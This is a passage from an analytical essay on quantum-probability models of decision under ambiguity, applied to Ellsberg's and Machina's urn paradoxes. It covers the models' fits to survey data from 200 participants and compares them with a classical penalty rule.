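Aerts and Sozzo model this urn with four axes, one for each colour. In the ground state, each colour has a probability of 1/4. They show that a state with no red or black balls favours f1 over f2, and one with no yellow or green balls favours f4 over f3.

They fitted the first version by again setting differences in expected utility equal to shares of participants, which had caused problems in their fit of Ellsberg's bets. The solution, converted into balls, is roughly as follows.

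| Comparison | Red | Yellow | Black | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 and f2 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| f3 and f4 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Only the difference between the numbers of yellow and black balls affects the preferences. This difference is 7 balls in the first comparison and 8 in the opposite direction in the second. As with Ellsberg's bets, two sets of ordinary probabilities would also explain these preferences.

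The model fits choices that Choquet and maxmin exclude, but the fit also shows how little the account explains about pondering. Pessimism can't explain the states in both urns. In Ellsberg's urn, the extreme states are the worst cases for the unpopular bets, but in Machina's urn, the state with no red or black balls is the best case for f1, and the state with no yellow or green balls is the best case for f4. In both urns, each extreme state makes the more popular bet look as good as possible compared with its rival, but researchers can use that rule only once they know which bet people prefer.

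### Tests on 200 people

In *Testing Ambiguity and Machina Preferences Within a Quantum-theoretic Framework for Decision-making*, Aerts, Geriente and colleagues (2017) gave Ellsberg's and Machina's bets to 200 colleagues and friends. They also included Machina's 50/51 urn, in which 50 balls are red or yellow and 51 are black or green.

In the 50/51 example, bet f1 pays $202 on red or yellow and $101 otherwise, so its odds are known. Bet f2 pays $202 on red or black and $101 otherwise. Its odds are unknown, but the extra ball gives it a slight advantage over f1 if the colours are evenly split within each group. Bets f3 and f4 both have unknown odds, and both pay $303 on red and nothing on green. Bet f3 pays $202 on yellow and $101 on black, and f4 swaps these two payoffs, so the extra ball favours f4. Machina suggested that people might choose f1 for its known odds and f4 for the extra ball.

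The table gives the number of people who made each combination of choices. The last two rows are L'Haridon and Placido's results. "Lower" is the version in the payoff table above, and "upper" is the version with a $75 prize.

| Test | f1, f4 | f2, f3 | f1, f3 | f2, f4 | Reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg, three colours | 125 | 6 | 38 | 31 | 65.5 |
| 50/51 | 59 | 17 | 57 | 67 | 38 |
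| Reflection, lower | 64 | 59 | 51 | 26 | 61.5 |
| Reflection, upper | 80 | 50 | 54 | 16 | 65 |
| Reflection, lower (94 students) | 44 | 24 | 11 | 15 | 72 |
| Reflection, upper (94 students) | 47 | 33 | 8 | 6 | 85 |

Aerts and colleagues count the 50/51 result as support for Machina, because 58 per cent preferred f1 to f2 and 63 per cent preferred f4 to f3. But the most common combination was f2 and f4, which is what expected utility theory predicts for someone who thinks the colours are evenly split. If people had made the two choices independently, about 73 would have chosen f1 and f4, but only 59 did. The overall majorities are therefore weak evidence of how individuals reason.

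In both versions of the reflection example, a majority preferred f1 to f2, but people were almost evenly divided between f3 and f4. Aerts and colleagues conclude that the participants weren't sensitive to informational symmetry and that Choquet expected utility may fit the results. But a person who follows Choquet expected utility would reverse only when indifferent, and 123 people reversed in one version and 130 in the other. Independent choices would have produced about 99 reversals in each. Much of this effect doesn't show in the overall shares because people reversed in both directions.

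The quantum model fits these results too, although the small majority in the lower version now favoured f3 instead of f4. In the fitted states, the urn has 7.8 yellow and 2.2 black balls in the first comparison, and 7.7 yellow and 2.3 black in the second. These probabilities are almost identical, so the two states are at right angles only because of their phases. A single set of ordinary probabilities, with yellow more likely than black, would produce both majorities. Aerts and colleagues note that their solution isn't unique.

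### What determines the state after pondering?

The Brussels model can fit a majority for f4 or for f3, and a reversal in either direction. To make predictions, it would need a rule that gives the new state from the bets and something known about the person beforehand. *A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility* instead derives the state from the choice it is meant to explain.

The group says in its defence that it didn't build the theory for these puzzles, but first used quantum models for concepts and their combinations and later extended them to decisions. Sozzo adds that explanations based on mental shortcuts and biases need a different method for each puzzle, while a single quantum framework covers them all. This is a good reason to explore the framework, but the work on concepts doesn't determine how many black balls an urn should seem to contain when someone compares two bets.

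Sozzo also points to decisions in which people switch between avoiding and seeking unknown odds. In his medical example, one doctor gives you a probability of having a serious disease, while others give much lower or much higher figures. If the first doctor's figure is low, you may fear the higher estimates and prefer the known probability. If it is high, the disagreement gives you hope, and you may prefer the uncertain probability.

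According to *A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility*, Kip Viscusi and Harrell Chesson reported in 1999 that managers became less averse to unknown odds as the probability of a loss rose, and at some point began to seek them. Sozzo writes that the quantum framework "predicts the possibility of such a shift". This is a weak prediction, because a model that allowed any change of state would also make it. A stronger one would give the probability of a loss at which people switch. Similarly, the variant of maxmin that weighs the best case against the worst can describe the switch only if the weights change with that probability.

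### A classical rule for both examples

Machina's bets are a problem for particular theories but not for classical probability as a whole, because a simple classical rule can handle them. The rule assigns equal probabilities to the colours in each group of balls, calculates the expected utility as usual, and then subtracts a fixed penalty for each group whose unknown split affects the payoff.

In the reflection example, all four bets have the same expected utility before the penalties. Bets f1 and f4 each have one penalty, and f2 and f3 each have two, so f1 and f4 are better. The same is true in the version with a $75 prize. In the 50/51 example, f1 has no penalty and each of the other bets has two. A moderate penalty makes f1 better than f2, and the extra ball makes f4 better than f3. The rule also gives the usual choices for Ellsberg's urn, where only f2 and f3 have a penalty.

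The rule is crude because it applies the same penalty whether the payoffs on two colours differ by one cent or by $50. In 2009 Marciano Siniscalchi, Machina's co-author on the survey of ambiguity theories, published a more developed theory on similar lines, called vector expected utility. It starts from one set of probabilities and adjusts a bet's value for its exposure to separate sources of ambiguity. It can accommodate the reflection example.

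Unlike the Brussels model, the penalty rule links people's choices across experiments. Anyone who chose f1 and f4 in Ellsberg's example should do the same in both reflection examples. Of the 200 participants, 125 made this choice for Ellsberg's urn, but only 64 did so in the lower version of the reflection test and 80 in the other. At least 61 people therefore broke the rule in the lower version. Some of them may have answered carelessly, but a single fixed penalty per person clearly isn't enough to explain these results.

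### A state of mind instead of a state of the urn

*Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (Eichberger and Pirner, 2017) applies quantum mathematics differently to Ellsberg's two urns. One urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other holds them in unknown proportions. The paper represents the unknown urn with one vector and the person's state of mind with another, then projects the urn's vector onto the state-of-mind vector.

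If the state of mind gives black a probability of q, the bet on black from the unknown urn has a value of cq and the bet on white has a value of c(1 − q), where c, the squared length of the projection, measures how well the two vectors match. For the known urn the match is perfect, so both bets have a value of 1/2. If both vectors for the unknown urn give black and white equal probabilities but their phases differ by 90 degrees, c is 1/2 and both bets on this urn have a value of only 1/4. A single state of mind therefore explains why people prefer the known urn for both colours.

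The phases help resolve the paradox here, which they don't in the Brussels models of these bets. But the solution depends on omitting the step of the Lüders rule that rescales the projected vector to length one. Rescaling would give the two bets values of q and 1 − q, and the paradox would return. Without it, the values of black and white add up to less than 1, like the weights in Choquet expected utility.

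The model's predictions also depend on where the utility scale has its zero. If losing $100 has a utility of −1 and losing nothing has a utility of 0, the bets in the example have a value of −1/4 with the unknown urn and −1/2 with the known one. The model then predicts that people will prefer unknown odds for losses. The business students whose choices Sozzo modelled did tend to prefer them when asked about missing a target, so this could become a useful prediction if there were a justification for the choice of zero.

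Eichberger and Pirner also compare their model with a review of 39 experiments, in which about 57 per cent of people were averse to ambiguity. In the model, 58.1 per cent of all possible parameter values produce this behaviour. They call this a "naive measure", and the share does depend on which quantity is assumed to be spread evenly. When the phase difference is 90 degrees, the share is 63 per cent if the amplitudes are spread evenly and 80 per cent if the probabilities are. They warn that the extra parameters expose the model to "the danger of arbitrariness".

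### Asking people what the urn contains

Eichberger and Pirner propose asking people to estimate the number of black and white balls in the unknown urn, which would fix one of the model's parameters. Aerts and Sozzo's similar question for the ground state could test the Brussels account if people answered it while pondering each pair of bets. Neither paper reports collecting such estimates, and the later tests on 200 people recorded only choices.

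The Brussels models predict different answers for Ellsberg's urn. Aerts and Sozzo's fit implies that people estimate about 4 black balls while comparing f1 with f2. The later fit by Aerts and colleagues implies about 23, even though a larger share of people avoided the unknown odds. The estimates differ because the later paper sets the utility of a prize equal to the square root of its dollar value, which makes the utility difference 10 instead of 2.373. The broader theory needs only a small shift, so even an estimate just below 30 would be compatible with it.

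Machina's reflection example would allow a sharper test. In the Brussels model, anyone who prefers both f1 and f4 must think yellow is more common than black in the first comparison and less common in the second. Under the penalty rule, people expect five balls of each colour both times. Researchers could toss a coin in front of each person to decide which one pair of bets to show them, so that the offer gave no clue to the urn's contents. They could then ask for an estimate of those contents before the person chose, so that nobody could adjust an estimate to justify a choice.

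If the estimates stayed even while the choices reversed, the model's probabilities would differ from the ones people report. A defender of the model could reply that asking for an estimate creates a new context and returns the urn to its ground state. Researchers could check this by comparing the choices of people who gave an estimate with those of people who didn't. If asking restored the ground state, the people who gave an estimate should be indifferent between the bets and reverse their choices no more often than chance.
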